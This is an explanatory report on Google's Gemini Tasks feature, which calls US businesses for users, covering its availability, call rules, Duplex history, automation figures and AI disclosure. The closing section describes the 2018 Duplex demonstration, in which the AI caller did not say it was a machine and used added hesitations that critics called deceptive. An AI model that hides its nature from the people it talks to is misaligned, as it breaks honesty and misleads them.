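# Gemini Tasks: Google's AI phone calls to US businesses

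## Google's November 2026 launch of AI calls to businesses

Gemini is Google's AI assistant, available as an app and a website. Since 17 November 2026, users in most of the United States have been able to ask it to call a business for them. The user describes an errand, such as reserving a table or finding out when a shop closes. Gemini then shows a brief with the request, the number it will dial and the information it will share. Once the user approves, it calls the business, talks in a synthesized voice with whoever answers, and afterwards gives the user a summary and a transcript. The business needs no special equipment because the call arrives on its ordinary phone line.

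The calling system is older than Gemini, the newest Google product to use it. Google first showed it in 2018 under the name Duplex, as software that could hold a spoken conversation with a local business. Owners of Google's Pixel phones could use it in 43 states by March 2019, according to *Google's AI Assistant Wants to Make Restaurant Reservations For You* (Newcomb, 2019). Yossi Matias and two colleagues write in Google Research's post *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* (20 November 2026) that Duplex has since worked "behind the scenes across many Google products".

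### What Google announced

Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president who runs the Gemini app, announced the calls in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). He also announced a larger change: Tasks, until then a feature for paying subscribers, became free in six countries.

Tasks is a mode of the app that users turn on with a switch on the home screen. In Tasks, Gemini carries out errands, while in the other mode, Chat, it answers questions. Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026) compares the work to a secretary's and lists booking appointments, completing purchases and signing in to websites. Faisal reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (2026) that Gemini phones a business when no website or booking form will handle the request. In Woodward's example, Gemini called two dealerships about a minivan that was due for service.

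The fullest account of the launch is by Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, who separates two sets of features that are easy to run together. One is Tasks itself, which Google offered free to what it called "hundreds of millions of people" in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. It runs on a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The other is a group of "advanced features, starting in the U.S.", which Woodward never listed in one place. Rijo pieced the list together, partly from footnotes and closing instructions:

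- telephone calls to businesses
- payments with tokenized cards, where a stand-in code replaces the card number
- requests to Gemini by text message
- requests by forwarded email

So the calls began as a national add-on to an international product, and much of the confusion about where they work comes from that.

### From Gemini Spark to Tasks

Gemini Tasks was called Gemini Spark for its first five months. Google's *Release Notes* for the Gemini app introduce Spark on 19 May 2026 as a "24/7 personal AI agent". Google gave it to trusted testers that day and promised a trial version within weeks to US adults who subscribed to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, which then started at $100 a month. On 30 June Google added Spark to the Gemini app for Mac, again only for Ultra subscribers. There it could sort folders, create documents from local files and work across Google's office software. Google's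 notes on Spark from those months do not mention phone calls.

*Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) says that Google dropped the name Spark in October. Rijo puts the introduction of the task mode five weeks before the free release, which would be about 13 October. Google's October post named only subscribers to AI Ultra and the cheaper AI Pro, the $19.99 plan in Rijo's headline. Google removed the subscription requirement with the free release.

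Spark therefore went from a test group to free general release in almost exactly six months. Steele lists the calls among the things Tasks could do as of the 17 November update, so earlier subscribers had not tried them in Tasks. Google already had other calling features in use, including one that Gemini operated on a single phone model.

### Where Tasks works and where the calls work

Calling is "not currently available in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, and Nebraska", according to the wording Rijo quotes. Google gave no reason for excluding these states. An earlier Google calling feature excluded the same five in July 2025, so the list was not drawn up for Gemini.

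That sentence does not specify whether the exclusion depends on the user's location or the business's. PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search*, reporting on the July 2025 feature, took the exclusion to cover both users and businesses in the five states. If Google applies the same rule to Tasks, it could not call a hotel in Montana for a person in Ohio, or the reverse. That is the more cautious reading, though it is based on a report about a different product.

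Tasks has launched outside the United States without the calling feature. Canada was one of the six launch countries, but NetNewsLedger's *Google brings AI business calls to Gemini Tasks, with Canadian rollout limited* (2026) told Ontario readers that they were getting the free assistant with only a limited rollout. Distance is not a technical obstacle, since Meta's rival assistant, Muse, could already call US businesses for people in Canada in September, as Blake (2026) noted in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait*.

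In December, Woodward announced that Tasks had reached 184 more markets and credited new Gemini models for the expansion. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported the news on 3 December and said Woodward hoped to add Europe next. The new markets and the original six make up the 190 countries in the headline of *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* (Kowalski, 2026). That count excludes the United Kingdom and the European Union.

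Simons lists calling businesses among the things Tasks can do but reports no new territory for the calls, and the conditions in force ten days earlier required both the caller and the business to be in the United States. Given this and the Canadian precedent, it is most likely that in early December Tasks works in 190 countries but its calls work only in 45 US states.

### Who can ask for a call, and which businesses Gemini can ring

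Google sets out its conditions in a help page for callers. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), which links to that page, gives them as follows. The user must

- be an adult
- be in the United States
- use a personal Google account
- have a device set to English

Gemini can call only verified US businesses with US telephone numbers. Users can start a call from the website or the mobile app. GeekRadar reports that some states have "further restrictions", but according to the wording Rijo quotes, the feature is unavailable in five states.

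The "personal account" condition presumably excludes accounts managed by an employer or school, so an office assistant could not use a company login to have Gemini call suppliers. GeekRadar does not define "verified". Google normally describes a business as verified once someone has proved that they represent it and so gained control of its Business Profile. The profile is the business's listing on Google Search and Maps, and it is also where the owner finds the settings for Google's automated calls. If the word has that meaning here, Tasks should not call a shop whose owner never claimed its listing.

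Users do not need a paid subscription, which affects how many calls businesses can expect. Rijo puts the Gemini app's audience at more than a billion people a month worldwide. Only some of them are in the 45 states, but Google has removed the price that would have kept most of those users from trying the feature.

### Google's other calls to businesses

Google calls businesses in several ways, which differ in who requests the call and what it is for. An automated call from Google to a restaurant may therefore not come from Tasks.

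| Calls | Who starts them | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in Gemini | A Gemini user, in their own words | Errands such as bookings and enquiries |
| Google Search and Maps | A customer, through a form or a set of questions | Appointments, restaurant waiting times, prices, stock |
| Ask Maps | A Google Maps user | Appointments and other requests to local businesses |
| Call for Me | The owner of a Pixel 11 phone | Bookings, quotes, phone menus, waiting on hold |
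| Listing checks | Google | Opening hours and stock for the business's own listing |

Google's calls from Search are the most similar to those from Tasks. Google began them on 16 July 2025 to check prices and availability for local services, and PYMNTS quotes its examples of pet grooming and dry cleaning. By November it had added calls to shops. The user searches for a product with "near me" or "nearby", scrolls down to an offer to confirm that it is in stock, and answers a few questions about what they want (Google, 2025). Google then calls local shops and sends the customer the answer by email or text message, according to its help page for businesses. The same page covers calls about appointment bookings and restaurant waiting times, and it lists the same five excluded states for all of these calls.

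Users can ask for more in Tasks than in Search, which offers a fixed set of errands, each with its own questions. In Tasks, as Faisal notes, users write the request freely, so it can include a preference for a window table or a car service that has to fit around a crowded calendar. Businesses used to short calls about whether an item is in stock may find the new calls longer and less predictable.

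Ask Maps, which lets people ask Google Maps questions in ordinary language, gained the ability to call businesses at almost the same time. Southern (2026) reported this in *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses*, just under sixteen hours before Woodward's post. Both products could call the same businesses, so an owner who noticed more automated calls that week would have had trouble telling which one was responsible.

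Call for Me is the easiest to confuse with Tasks, since Gemini does the talking in both. *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly, 2026) describes it as an experiment for the Pixel 11. It came out in September, two months before the calls from Tasks. Blake lists much stricter requirements: the user needs a Pixel 11, a US SIM card, a paid Google AI subscription and a test version of Google's phone app. The call uses the user's own mobile connection and number, so the carrier charges for it as usual. The user can listen in and take over at any point. Reports from September and early October about Gemini's calls concern this feature, and their details may not apply to Tasks.

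Google also calls or texts businesses without a customer's request to confirm details on their Business Profiles, such as opening hours or whether an item is in stock. It makes other calls to map a business's phone tree, the recorded menu that tells callers which button to press. The Business Profile settings have separate switches for "Bookings and enquiries from customers" and for keeping the profile up to date. Google's help page lists states where it does not call on behalf of customers about bookings, waiting times, or product and service details. The page does not extend that exclusion to listing checks, so a business in an excluded state such as Nebraska could still receive an automated call from Google.

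Users can also ask Gemini to dial a number through the phone's own calling app, as Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* explains. The user, rather than an AI, then speaks to the business.

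## What Gemini may do, agree to and refuse on a call

Gemini may agree only to what the user has approved in the brief. If the business asks for something else, Gemini ends the call and reports back, according to GeekRadar. Google also prohibits some actions, such as paying by card over the phone, even with the user's approval.

### The call to two Honda dealerships

Google's main example of a call comes from Woodward. The check-engine light had come on in his family's 2019 Honda Odyssey minivan, and he asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book a service appointment early on Friday. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that Gemini found the dealerships on Google Maps, called both at once, waited on hold, booked a time and added it to his calendar, all in less than five minutes. Steele adds that Gemini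 matched the appointment to the free time in Woodward's Google Calendar.

This is Google's demonstration, described by the executive responsible for the product. It shows a call that went well, for a job that a dealership's service desk handles many times a day. Neither summary says which dealership got the booking or what Gemini told the other one.

In this example, Gemini mostly saved Woodward from waiting. A person with one phone would have called the dealerships one at a time and might have sat on hold twice. Woodward only had to write the request and approve the brief.

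### From the request to the brief

The user starts by describing the errand, and the more detail they give, the more Gemini can settle by itself. Blake reports that Google advises users of its Pixel calling feature to give dates, times, preferences and alternatives, and the same advice suits Tasks. In GeekRadar's restaurant examples, the user says that 7:30 would also work, that the party needs space for a stroller, or that they would rather have no booking than an outdoor table.

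The user can name a business or, like Woodward, describe one and let Gemini find it. If Gemini chooses, there is a small risk that it will book the wrong branch of a chain that has several in the same city. The user can catch this mistake before the call by checking the number in the brief.

The brief also lists the information that Gemini will share, so by approving it, the user decides which details leave the account. In Tasks, Gemini can look up far more than a business needs to know. Newsroom America lists emails, passwords, photos and payment cards among the data Gemini can use. To book Woodward's appointment, Gemini had to check his calendar, but the dealership only needed to know who was coming, when, and with what car.

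Users give their approval earlier for a phone call than for an online purchase. When Gemini shops on a website, it can wait for the user to confirm before it clicks "Buy". A receptionist won't hold for ten minutes while the user decides, so users have to think of the likely questions and answer them before the call.

### During and after the call

Woodward's example shows that Gemini can wait on hold. Accounts of Tasks include less detail about recorded menus, such as those where callers press 1 for sales. Google's Pixel feature can get through them, and Tasks probably can too, since many businesses large enough to have hold music also have a menu.

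When someone answers, Gemini says that it is an AI and that the call is recorded, then makes its request. A question about opening hours is usually settled as soon as the business answers it. Bookings are harder because the business can make a counteroffer. Faisal reports that Gemini can adapt when a receptionist proposes a different time. However, Gemini can accept that time only if the brief allows it, and otherwise has to turn it down.

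The summary Gemini provides after the call is enough for a simple question. For a booking, the transcript is also worth reading, because the business may have set conditions that a one-line summary leaves out.

### Permitted and prohibited jobs

Google has separate help pages for Tasks and Call for Me, the Pixel 11 feature. The table compares the rules GeekRadar reports for Tasks with those Blake reports for Call for Me. "Probably" marks an inference.

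| Action on a call | Tasks | Call for Me |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about opening hours | Yes | Yes |
| Make a booking | Yes | Yes |
| Ask about stock or get a quote | Probably | Yes |
| Change or cancel a booking | Probably | Yes |
| Pay, or give a card number | No | No |
| Share passwords or health information | No specific ban reported | No |
| Call emergency services | Probably not | No |
| Make telemarketing calls | No specific ban reported | No |
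| Make unlimited calls in a day | No limit reported | No |

Tasks very likely covers questions about stock and prices, because users write requests in their own words and Google already makes such calls from Search. It could plausibly also handle changes to existing bookings, although the clearest examples come from the Pixel feature. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a customer who has ordered one pizza and has Gemini call the restaurant to add another.

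Call for Me can also place new orders, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you*. Blake reports that it cannot complete financial transactions, but the two reports can both be true if the customer pays on collection or delivery. A restaurant that wants payment before cooking would have to get it directly from the customer.

The clearest prohibition that applies to Tasks is that Gemini may not give out card numbers on a call, even with the user's approval. Steele describes a looser rule, under which Gemini needs the user's approval before it gives out payment or private account information. Her description covers everything Gemini does in Tasks, including shopping on websites, where it can pay.

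The other bans are documented only for Call for Me. Tasks should be unable to reach emergency services anyway, because it calls only verified businesses. That restriction would not prevent telemarketing, though Google has good reason to forbid it in Tasks too. For example, a caterer could ask Gemini to call restaurants and offer them a service, and those restaurants could all be verified businesses.

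Under Call for Me's rule on health information, Gemini could presumably ask a clinic for its next free appointment, but it could not explain the user's symptoms. If Tasks has no such ban, the main protection is the user's review of the brief, and a user in a hurry may approve sharing more than the clinic's front desk needs to know.

### A later table, a deposit and other hard cases

Suppose a user wants a table at 7:00 and the restaurant can only offer 7:30. Gemini can accept if the brief lists 7:30 as an alternative. If the brief lists only 7:00, Gemini should end the call and report back. Many real requests are vaguer, such as "around seven" or "dinner on Friday", and Google's rule, as GeekRadar reports it, does not specify how generously Gemini should read them. If Gemini reads them too strictly, the restaurant may give the 7:30 table to someone else before the user sees the report. A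 user can avoid the problem by writing "any time from 6:30 to 8:00".

If a restaurant asks for a deposit, Gemini cannot pay it or give a card number over the phone, so the user has to take over the arrangement. The restaurant decides whether to hold the table in the meantime. If it takes deposits on its website, Gemini might be able to pay there once the user confirms, since Tasks can make online purchases. GeekRadar does not mention that option and leaves the next step to the user.

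The reported rules do not cover whether Gemini may accept a place on a waiting list when the user asked for a table. Read strictly, the brief does not allow it, but a looser reading would, on the grounds that joining does no harm when the user can still decline the table. GeekRadar recommends checking what the restaurant agreed to when it could offer only the list, which suggests that Gemini sometimes returns with such a place. Users can easily mistake this for a booking. The restaurant will also need a number to call when a table comes free, so the place may be of little use unless the brief lets Gemini share the user's number.

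A cancellation fee differs from a deposit because nobody has to pay during the call. If the restaurant wants a card number to secure the fee, Gemini has to refuse. If the host only asks whether the customer accepts a $25 charge for not turning up, and the brief doesn't mention a fee, Gemini should end the call and report the condition.

That rule applies only if the host asks. Some hosts mention the fee only after confirming the table, and some restaurants state it only on their websites. It is unclear whether Gemini should treat a condition the host merely mentions as a request outside the brief. The user might learn of the fee only from the transcript, which won't include it if nobody mentioned it on the call.

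Parallel calls could produce two bookings. If both Honda dealerships had offered Woodward 8:00 on Friday within seconds of each other, each offer would have matched his request, and Gemini could have accepted both without breaking the rule about the brief. Google could prevent this by allowing only one call to make a booking, or by having Gemini collect both offers before it accepts one. Woodward seems to have got only one appointment, but neither Newsroom America nor Steele explains how Gemini avoided a second.

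A double booking would mostly hurt the business, which would keep a mechanic free for a car that never arrived. A careful user could first have Gemini ask both dealerships what slots they have, then approve another call to book one. This takes longer, and the slot may be gone by then.

### Whether the user is bound by Gemini's agreement

Google's rules, as GeekRadar reports them, limit what Gemini should accept. They don't address whether a business can hold the user to what Gemini accepts, which is a question of contract law.

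A user has the weakest case for disputing a booking when Gemini stays within the brief. Someone who approves a brief allowing a table at 7:00 or 7:30 has agreed to either time. If Gemini books 7:30, the restaurant can reasonably treat the booking as the customer's own, much as it would if a friend or secretary had called.

Mistakes are harder to judge. Suppose Gemini accepts a cancellation fee that the user never approved. The user can point to the brief, but the restaurant never saw it. The restaurant kept a table free because it heard a customer's assistant accept its terms. Arguably, Google should bear the cost, since its system made the mistake. The transcript could show what Gemini agreed to, but not which of the three should pay.

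Restaurant bookings will usually involve small sums, because a restaurant without a card number has no easy way to collect a no-show fee. Repairs and other services can cost much more. Users can set a spending cap in Tasks, but Newsroom America describes it as a control on purchases, so it may not stop Gemini from agreeing on the phone to a service that the user pays for later. Users worried about the price can put a maximum in the request itself.

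### How Call for Me differs

Call for Me involves the user much more in the call than Tasks does, though it starts in a similar way. The user makes a request, which can include "@Call for me", and approves a summary of it before Gemini dials.

Oberoi explains that the feature builds on two older Pixel tools. Direct My Call transcribes a business's recorded menu and shows the options on the screen. Hold for Me alerts the user when a person comes back on the line. With either tool, users still have to place the call and do the talking. Call for Me combines the two and adds a voice that can make the request.

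The call comes from the user's own number, so a restaurant with a waiting list can see which number to call back. Gemini also gives the user's name at the start, according to Blake. The user can listen in and follow a live transcript. If the user takes over, Gemini announces the change before it leaves the call. Afterwards, the Phone app keeps a recording and the transcript. GeekRadar's account of Tasks mentions a summary and transcript but no way to listen in or take over.

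The option to take over the call would help with most of the hard cases. If the restaurant asks for a deposit, the user can join and read out the card number, since the ban applies only to Gemini. The user can also decide on the spot whether to accept a 7:30 table or a cancellation fee. Double bookings should be less likely too, because the feature uses the phone's own line and so probably handles one call at a time.

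These advantages depend on the user paying attention during the call, so Gemini saves them less time. Tasks is therefore better suited to errands the user can fully describe in advance. For a booking that may involve a deposit or an awkward choice, Call for Me looks like the better tool for those who have it.

Google may later let Call for Me call people as well as businesses. *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck, 2026) reported signs that Gemini could call a user's friends and family to pass on information, or to ask a question and report the answer. Schenck presented this as a possible expansion, and Google may never release it.

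### How often the calls succeed

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of the calls from Tasks. The Pixel feature, Call for Me, has had little testing either. Lilly wrote about it the day after its release but had not been able to try it. Google Research published an account of the calling system in November, but GeekRadar notes that the account gives no success rate for bookings at noisy restaurants.

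The closest thing to a hands-on test concerns Google's older calls from Search. In Tom's Guide's *I couldn’t find a Labubu toy anywhere*, a reporter used them to look for a popular collectible doll and quickly found one. The reporter most valued not having to ask every store the same question. This is one success with an easy kind of call, since a shop only has to say whether it has the doll, so it provides little evidence about how Gemini handles a counteroffer.

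Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reports that Duplex had completed more than a million bookings since its launch. This shows that many businesses will take a booking from an automated caller, but Google did not say how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. The bookings were also made by an earlier version of the system, which handled a narrower range of jobs than Tasks does.

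Google accepts that Tasks still makes errors. Woodward wrote that testing had not "eliminated all of them" and asked users to report problems with a thumbs-down. The statement covers everything Tasks does, including shopping and reading bills, so it doesn't show how often phone calls go wrong.

Some calls will fail because the business does not want to talk to an AI. TechSpot reports that businesses began hanging up on Meta's Muse when they realized they were talking to an AI. Meta then tried human contractors for some calls, but stopped after privacy concerns and problems with some call-center operators. Gemini also discloses that it is an AI, so businesses may hang up on it too, however well it speaks.

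A good test would count how many calls reached a person and how many got the user what they had asked for. It would also compare Gemini's summaries with the businesses' own records. If the summary lists a table for Friday but the restaurant has written down Saturday, the user may not find out until they arrive.

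## How the system holds a phone conversation

To book a table by phone, Gemini has to work out which times are free from what a person says, often over a poor line, instead of picking from a list as it does on a website. It also has to answer before the person wonders whether anyone is there. Google has worked on these problems since 2018 and has changed its method twice, first adding a general language model and then moving the calls to Gemini.

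### Why a call is harder than a booking form

A booking form asks for the date, time and party size separately and accepts only answers it can use, but a restaurant host on the phone can answer in any way. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), the post that introduced the system, gives the example of an employee explaining opening hours. The employee gives split hours for Tuesday through Thursday, starts to give a single set of hours for Friday through Sunday, then corrects this to Friday and Saturday. A human listener follows this easily, but software has to work out that the second version replaces the first.

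Speech recognition makes more mistakes on phone calls because people speak faster and less clearly to each other than to a machine. Background noise and bad lines add to the mistakes. A misheard sentence can also make later ones harder to interpret. "Ok for 4" can mean four o'clock or four people, and the software may need a sentence from much earlier in the call to tell which. If it misheard that sentence, it can't reliably choose between the two meanings.

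Callers also have to follow unwritten conventions. People ask "can you hear me?", interrupt someone reading out a phone number to ask them to start again, and put each other on hold. A one-second silence after "can you hold?" means something different from a two-minute one. In a restaurant, a second voice might have nothing to do with the call and belong to someone standing at the counter, as GeekRadar points out.

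The caller also has to handle counteroffers. A host with no table at 7:00 may suggest 7:30, seats at the bar or Saturday, and the caller must recognize each of these as an offer and decide whether it is acceptable. A booking form can avoid this by hiding the times that are taken.

### The 2018 design

Google made the problem manageable by limiting Duplex to subjects on which it had been extensively trained. Duplex could not hold a general conversation. Google planned to test it first on restaurant reservations, hair appointments and holiday opening hours.

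In the design that Leviathan and Matias describe, speech recognition software turned the other person's words into text. The text went to a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence piece by piece and keeps a memory of the earlier pieces. This suits conversation, where the meaning of "four" can depend on something said a minute ago. The network also received features of the audio, the history of the conversation, and facts such as the service the customer wanted and the time of day. The system used these inputs to produce the text of a reply.

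Google trained the network on anonymized phone conversations. Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* describes the network as using both call audio and context, including the purpose of each call. Google trained the part that interpreted speech separately for each job, though training for every job could draw on a shared collection of calls. A version trained to book tables therefore needed further training before it could book haircuts.

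Speech synthesis software then read the reply aloud. Google combined two methods to control the intonation. One joined fragments of recorded speech, and the other generated speech with neural networks called Tacotron and WaveNet. Google also added "hmm" and "uh", which could cover a join between two very different-sounding fragments or fill a wait while the software was still working. In Google's user studies, conversations with these hesitations sounded more natural. The human-sounding voice also caused a dispute in 2018 over whether people knew they were talking to a machine.

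Duplex varied how quickly it replied. Someone who says "hello?" expects an immediate answer, so Duplex then used faster but less reliable models to interpret speech. In extreme cases, it used a rough approximation instead of waiting for the recurrent network, and could reply in under 100 milliseconds, usually with more hesitant wording. Google found that a longer delay sometimes sounded more natural after a very complicated sentence, so Duplex could also wait on purpose.

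When Duplex detected a task it could not complete, such as an unusually complex appointment, it signaled a human operator, who could finish the job. Experienced operators also helped train Duplex for each new kind of call by following live calls and correcting it as it talked, until it was good enough to call alone.

### From LaMDA to Gemini 4

Google was using LaMDA, a language model it had built for dialogue, on live calls by 2022, according to GeekRadar. A language model learns from a very large amount of general text, so it can handle wording that never came up in recorded restaurant calls. But separate software still tracked the progress of the call. In a booking, it might record that the host had agreed to Friday but had not yet asked for a name.

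GeekRadar does not explain why Google kept the tracking software. Google probably did so because language models of that period could produce a fluent sentence that contradicted something already settled. If the model had said "Saturday" after agreeing to Friday, the host might well have written down Saturday.

The present system can work from a written description of the job, including the alternatives the user would accept. This removes the main limit of the 2018 design, in which a model trained on restaurant bookings needed many new examples before it could handle another type of business. Tasks can therefore take requests in the user's own words, even though Google could not have collected training calls for every possible errand.

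Accounts differ on how much of the work Gemini does. Faisal reports that the "whole calling stack" runs on Gemini 4 models, including Hydrogen and Neon, which interpret what the other person says, plan the call and speak. GeekRadar reports that Google uses specialist audio and timing models alongside Gemini so that the agent can stop and let the other person speak. GeekRadar's account is probably more accurate because it includes a specific job for the specialist models that is missing from Faisal's list. The two accounts would also be consistent if Google had built the specialist models from Gemini 4. It is unclear from either account whether separate software still tracks the state of the call, as it did in 2022.

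In *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, McNeal (2026) reported on 2 December that Google's new model for spoken conversation had cut response times more than threefold. McNeal lists the Gemini app and Google Search among the places where it is available, but does not mention phone calls to businesses. Tasks had started making calls two weeks earlier, so it presumably began with a different model. If Google moves the calls to the new model, hosts should notice fewer awkward gaps, but faster replies would not help Gemini judge whether the host has finished speaking.

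### A pause and a counteroffer, step by step

Suppose Gemini asks for a table for four at 7:00 on Friday, and the brief also allows 7:30. The host says "let me see" and goes quiet. A few seconds later, someone else asks the host where the menus are. The host answers, comes back to the phone and offers 7:30, adding "if that's ok for four".

The table divides the work among the kinds of components Google has described since 2018. Google may divide the work differently in the current system.

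| Moment in the call | Component | What it must decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me see", then silence | Timing | Has the host finished, or is more coming? |
| A question about menus | Audio | Is this voice talking to the caller? |
| The host offers a time | Speech recognition | Was it "seven-thirty" or "eleven-thirty"? |
| The same offer | Language model | Is this a refusal or a counteroffer, and does the brief allow it? |
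| "Ok for four" | Conversation tracking | Is "four" the time or the size of the party? |
| Gemini's reply | Speech synthesis and timing | How soon should the reply start, and how should it sound? |

If Gemini treats the pause as the end of the host's turn, it will repeat its request while the host is still reading the diary. If it waits through every pause, a host who has finished will think the line is dead. The host's words help distinguish the two cases, since "let me see" suggests that more is coming and "seven-thirty is all I have" does not. A timing model that measured only the length of the silence would miss that difference.

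Ignoring the second voice is right here but would be a poor general rule, because a second voice might belong to a manager who has taken the phone from the host. Gemini would then have to continue the booking with the new speaker and retain what the first one said.

The offer is easier to handle. The host never says "no" to 7:00, so Gemini has to infer that 7:00 is unavailable and that 7:30 would replace it. The brief allows 7:30, so Gemini can accept. Repeating the time aloud would let the host correct a speech recognition error. Otherwise, Gemini might agree to 7:30 when the host had said 11:30.

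By this point in the call, the system should interpret "Ok for four" as four people, because Gemini asked for a table for four at the start and the two sides have been discussing an evening booking. This works only if the system has kept both facts. The 2018 network kept them in its memory and the conversation history it received, while the 2022 system had separate software to track progress.

### How many calls needed a person

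Google's early figures for Duplex were modest. Leviathan and Matias wrote in 2018 that it completed "the majority of its tasks" without human involvement. TechRadar's *Google Assistant can now make vocal restaurant reservations in 43 states* cites another claim from that year, that Duplex made accurate requests 80% of the time. An accurate request does not always lead to a booking, since the restaurant may have no table.

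Clearer numbers came out in May 2019, when The New York Times tested Duplex and questioned Google about it. Google confirmed that people in call centers started about 25% of the calls, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). People also had to step in on about 15% of the calls that the software started, according to Android Police's *25 percent of Google Duplex calls are actually conducted by humans* (2019). Two years later, The Verge's *Google's AI reservation service Duplex is now available in 49 states* put that share at 19%.

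The Verge counted calls that a person had to complete, while Android Police counted calls in which a person intervened at some point. That difference cannot explain the gap between their figures, because every call a person completes includes an intervention, so The Verge's figure should be lower. The 15% figure has better support, since two outlets published it within days of Google's statement.

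At either rate, a little over 60 of every 100 calls ran from start to finish without human help. People placed about 25 of the 100, and the software placed the other 75. A person then joined about 11 of those 75 at the lower rate, or 14 at the higher one.

The New York Times saw more human involvement than Google reported. Its reporters tried more than a dozen bookings over several days, and human callers made three of the four that succeeded. Four bookings are too few to show that Google's figures were wrong. The waiter who took the one successful automated call said it was "like a real person talking", according to Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* (2019).

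People placed many of the calls for reasons unrelated to how well Duplex could talk. Google told Android Authority that, before dialing, the system checked each request for a name that suggested spam or a prank, a phone number from outside the United States, or a restaurant inside a hotel, and passed doubtful cases to a person. In one of the newspaper's tests, a man with an Irish accent called a Thai restaurant because Google did not know whether it took reservations.

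The 25% therefore mostly reflects Google's caution about which calls to automate, while the 15% or 19% is a better measure of how Duplex coped once a conversation had begun. Duplex did sometimes fail, and Engadget mentions a call in which it seemed to miss cues that reservations were available.

Nick Fox, then the executive in charge of Google Assistant, said Google was not "aggressively" trying to remove the operators, 9to5Google reported. He was concerned that businesses would have a worse experience if the software took over too soon.

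By October 2020, Google described 99% of Duplex calls as "entirely automated" and credited better speech recognition, speech synthesis and language models. These probably helped, but the 2019 and 2020 figures may also cover different mixes of calls. The 2019 figures covered calls that people requested through Google Assistant, while the 2020 figure covered all Duplex calls. By then, Google was also using Duplex on a large scale to check opening hours and services such as takeout, and a call just to check opening hours is much easier to automate than a booking. Google had made more than three million updates to listings since the start of the pandemic, compared with more than a million bookings since Duplex launched.

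The 99% figure also measures only whether a person helped the system, so a call in which the host hung up after five seconds would count as entirely automated.

### Operators and performance figures in 2026

A request outside the brief ends a call from Tasks, and the user may then have to call back. Neither GeekRadar nor Faisal mentions human operators in these calls. In 2018, Duplex signaled an operator when an appointment became too complicated, so the business might still have completed the booking on the same call.

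This suggests that Google no longer relies on operators to rescue calls, but they could still monitor some calls for quality or help train the system, as they did in 2018. An operator who joined a call could hear the details the user had approved for sharing with the business.

GeekRadar and Faisal describe the new design in Google Research's November 2026 post but quote no performance figures from it. They give no current automation rate, which would help to settle the matter. They also give no success rate for noisy restaurants, no response delay to compare with the 100 milliseconds of 2018, and no count of how often Gemini talks over the person who answers.

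## How a business is told that the caller is an AI

People who answer a call from Tasks should hear a disclosure before Gemini makes its request, but Google's exact wording is uncertain. GeekRadar, which links to Google's instructions for callers, reports that the restaurant hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. Faisal reports that the person hears that an automated system is calling from Google. Neither quotes the disclosure, so both are probably paraphrasing.

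The difference could affect how a busy host reacts. "Automated system" might mean a recorded message or a menu, which many people hang up on, while "AI assistant" suggests a caller that will respond to what the host says.

Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts* gives sample openings for some of the company's automated calls. In one, the caller is "calling from Google Maps to update your business hours". In another, the caller says, "This is an automated service from Google", and then asks about vegetarian dishes. Both mention call recording. Both calls check listing details, and the page has no sample of a call made for a customer. It does list reservations and appointments among the reasons Google might call, and it says businesses will be told that the call is from Google and what it is about.

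GeekRadar's version is probably closer to the wording in Tasks. Blake also reports that Google describes the caller in Call for Me as an "AI assistant", whereas Faisal's phrase resembles the one Google used earlier for Duplex. The wording may also vary from call to call.

### Four things a caller can disclose

An AI caller can disclose that it is a machine, which company runs it, which customer it is calling for, and that it is recording the call. A host who knows the caller is a machine can decide how to speak to it. A manager who knows the company's name can complain to it, and the restaurant can hold a reservation under the customer's name. The table shows what Google's calls currently disclose at the start.

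| Call | Machine | Company | Customer | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Yes | Google | Not reported | Yes |
| Call for Me | Yes | Not reported | User's name | Yes |
| Listing checks | Yes | Google | No customer involved | Yes |

In Tasks, the restaurant will normally learn the customer's name later in the call, since most bookings need one and the user can approve sharing it in the brief. If the user only wants to know when a shop closes, Gemini may never give a name, but human callers don't usually give one for that either. A garage asked for a detailed quote might care more about not knowing the name, because the anonymous customer could be a competitor.

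A caller can falsely claim to be from Google, and Google warns on the same help page about people who say they work "with Google" or "for Google" to sell marketing schemes. It says its automated calls come from a set of designated numbers and never ask the business to pay or to sign up for a service, so a host can treat a request for a card number as a sign of fraud. The list of numbers would not help a business identify Call for Me calls, which come from the customer's own number.

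### The 2018 demonstration and Google's promise

Google introduced Duplex at its developer conference in May 2018, where its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. The caller did not disclose in either recording that it was an AI. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, reported that the people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called this "horrifying" and also objected to the added "ummm" and "aaah" as a way to deceive the listener.

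Google had mentioned transparency before the criticism began. In their post introducing Duplex, Leviathan and Matias called it "a key part" of giving users and businesses a good experience, and said Google would experiment with the right approach over the coming months. But they wrote about making the *intent* of the call clear, which a caller can do, for example by asking for a haircut on Friday, without revealing that it is a machine.

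Google made a more specific promise two days after the demonstration. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in" and would make sure the system was "appropriately identified". The spokesperson called the recordings an early technology demo. That was a weak defense of the calls, since Leviathan and Matias had said the published examples were conversations with real businesses.

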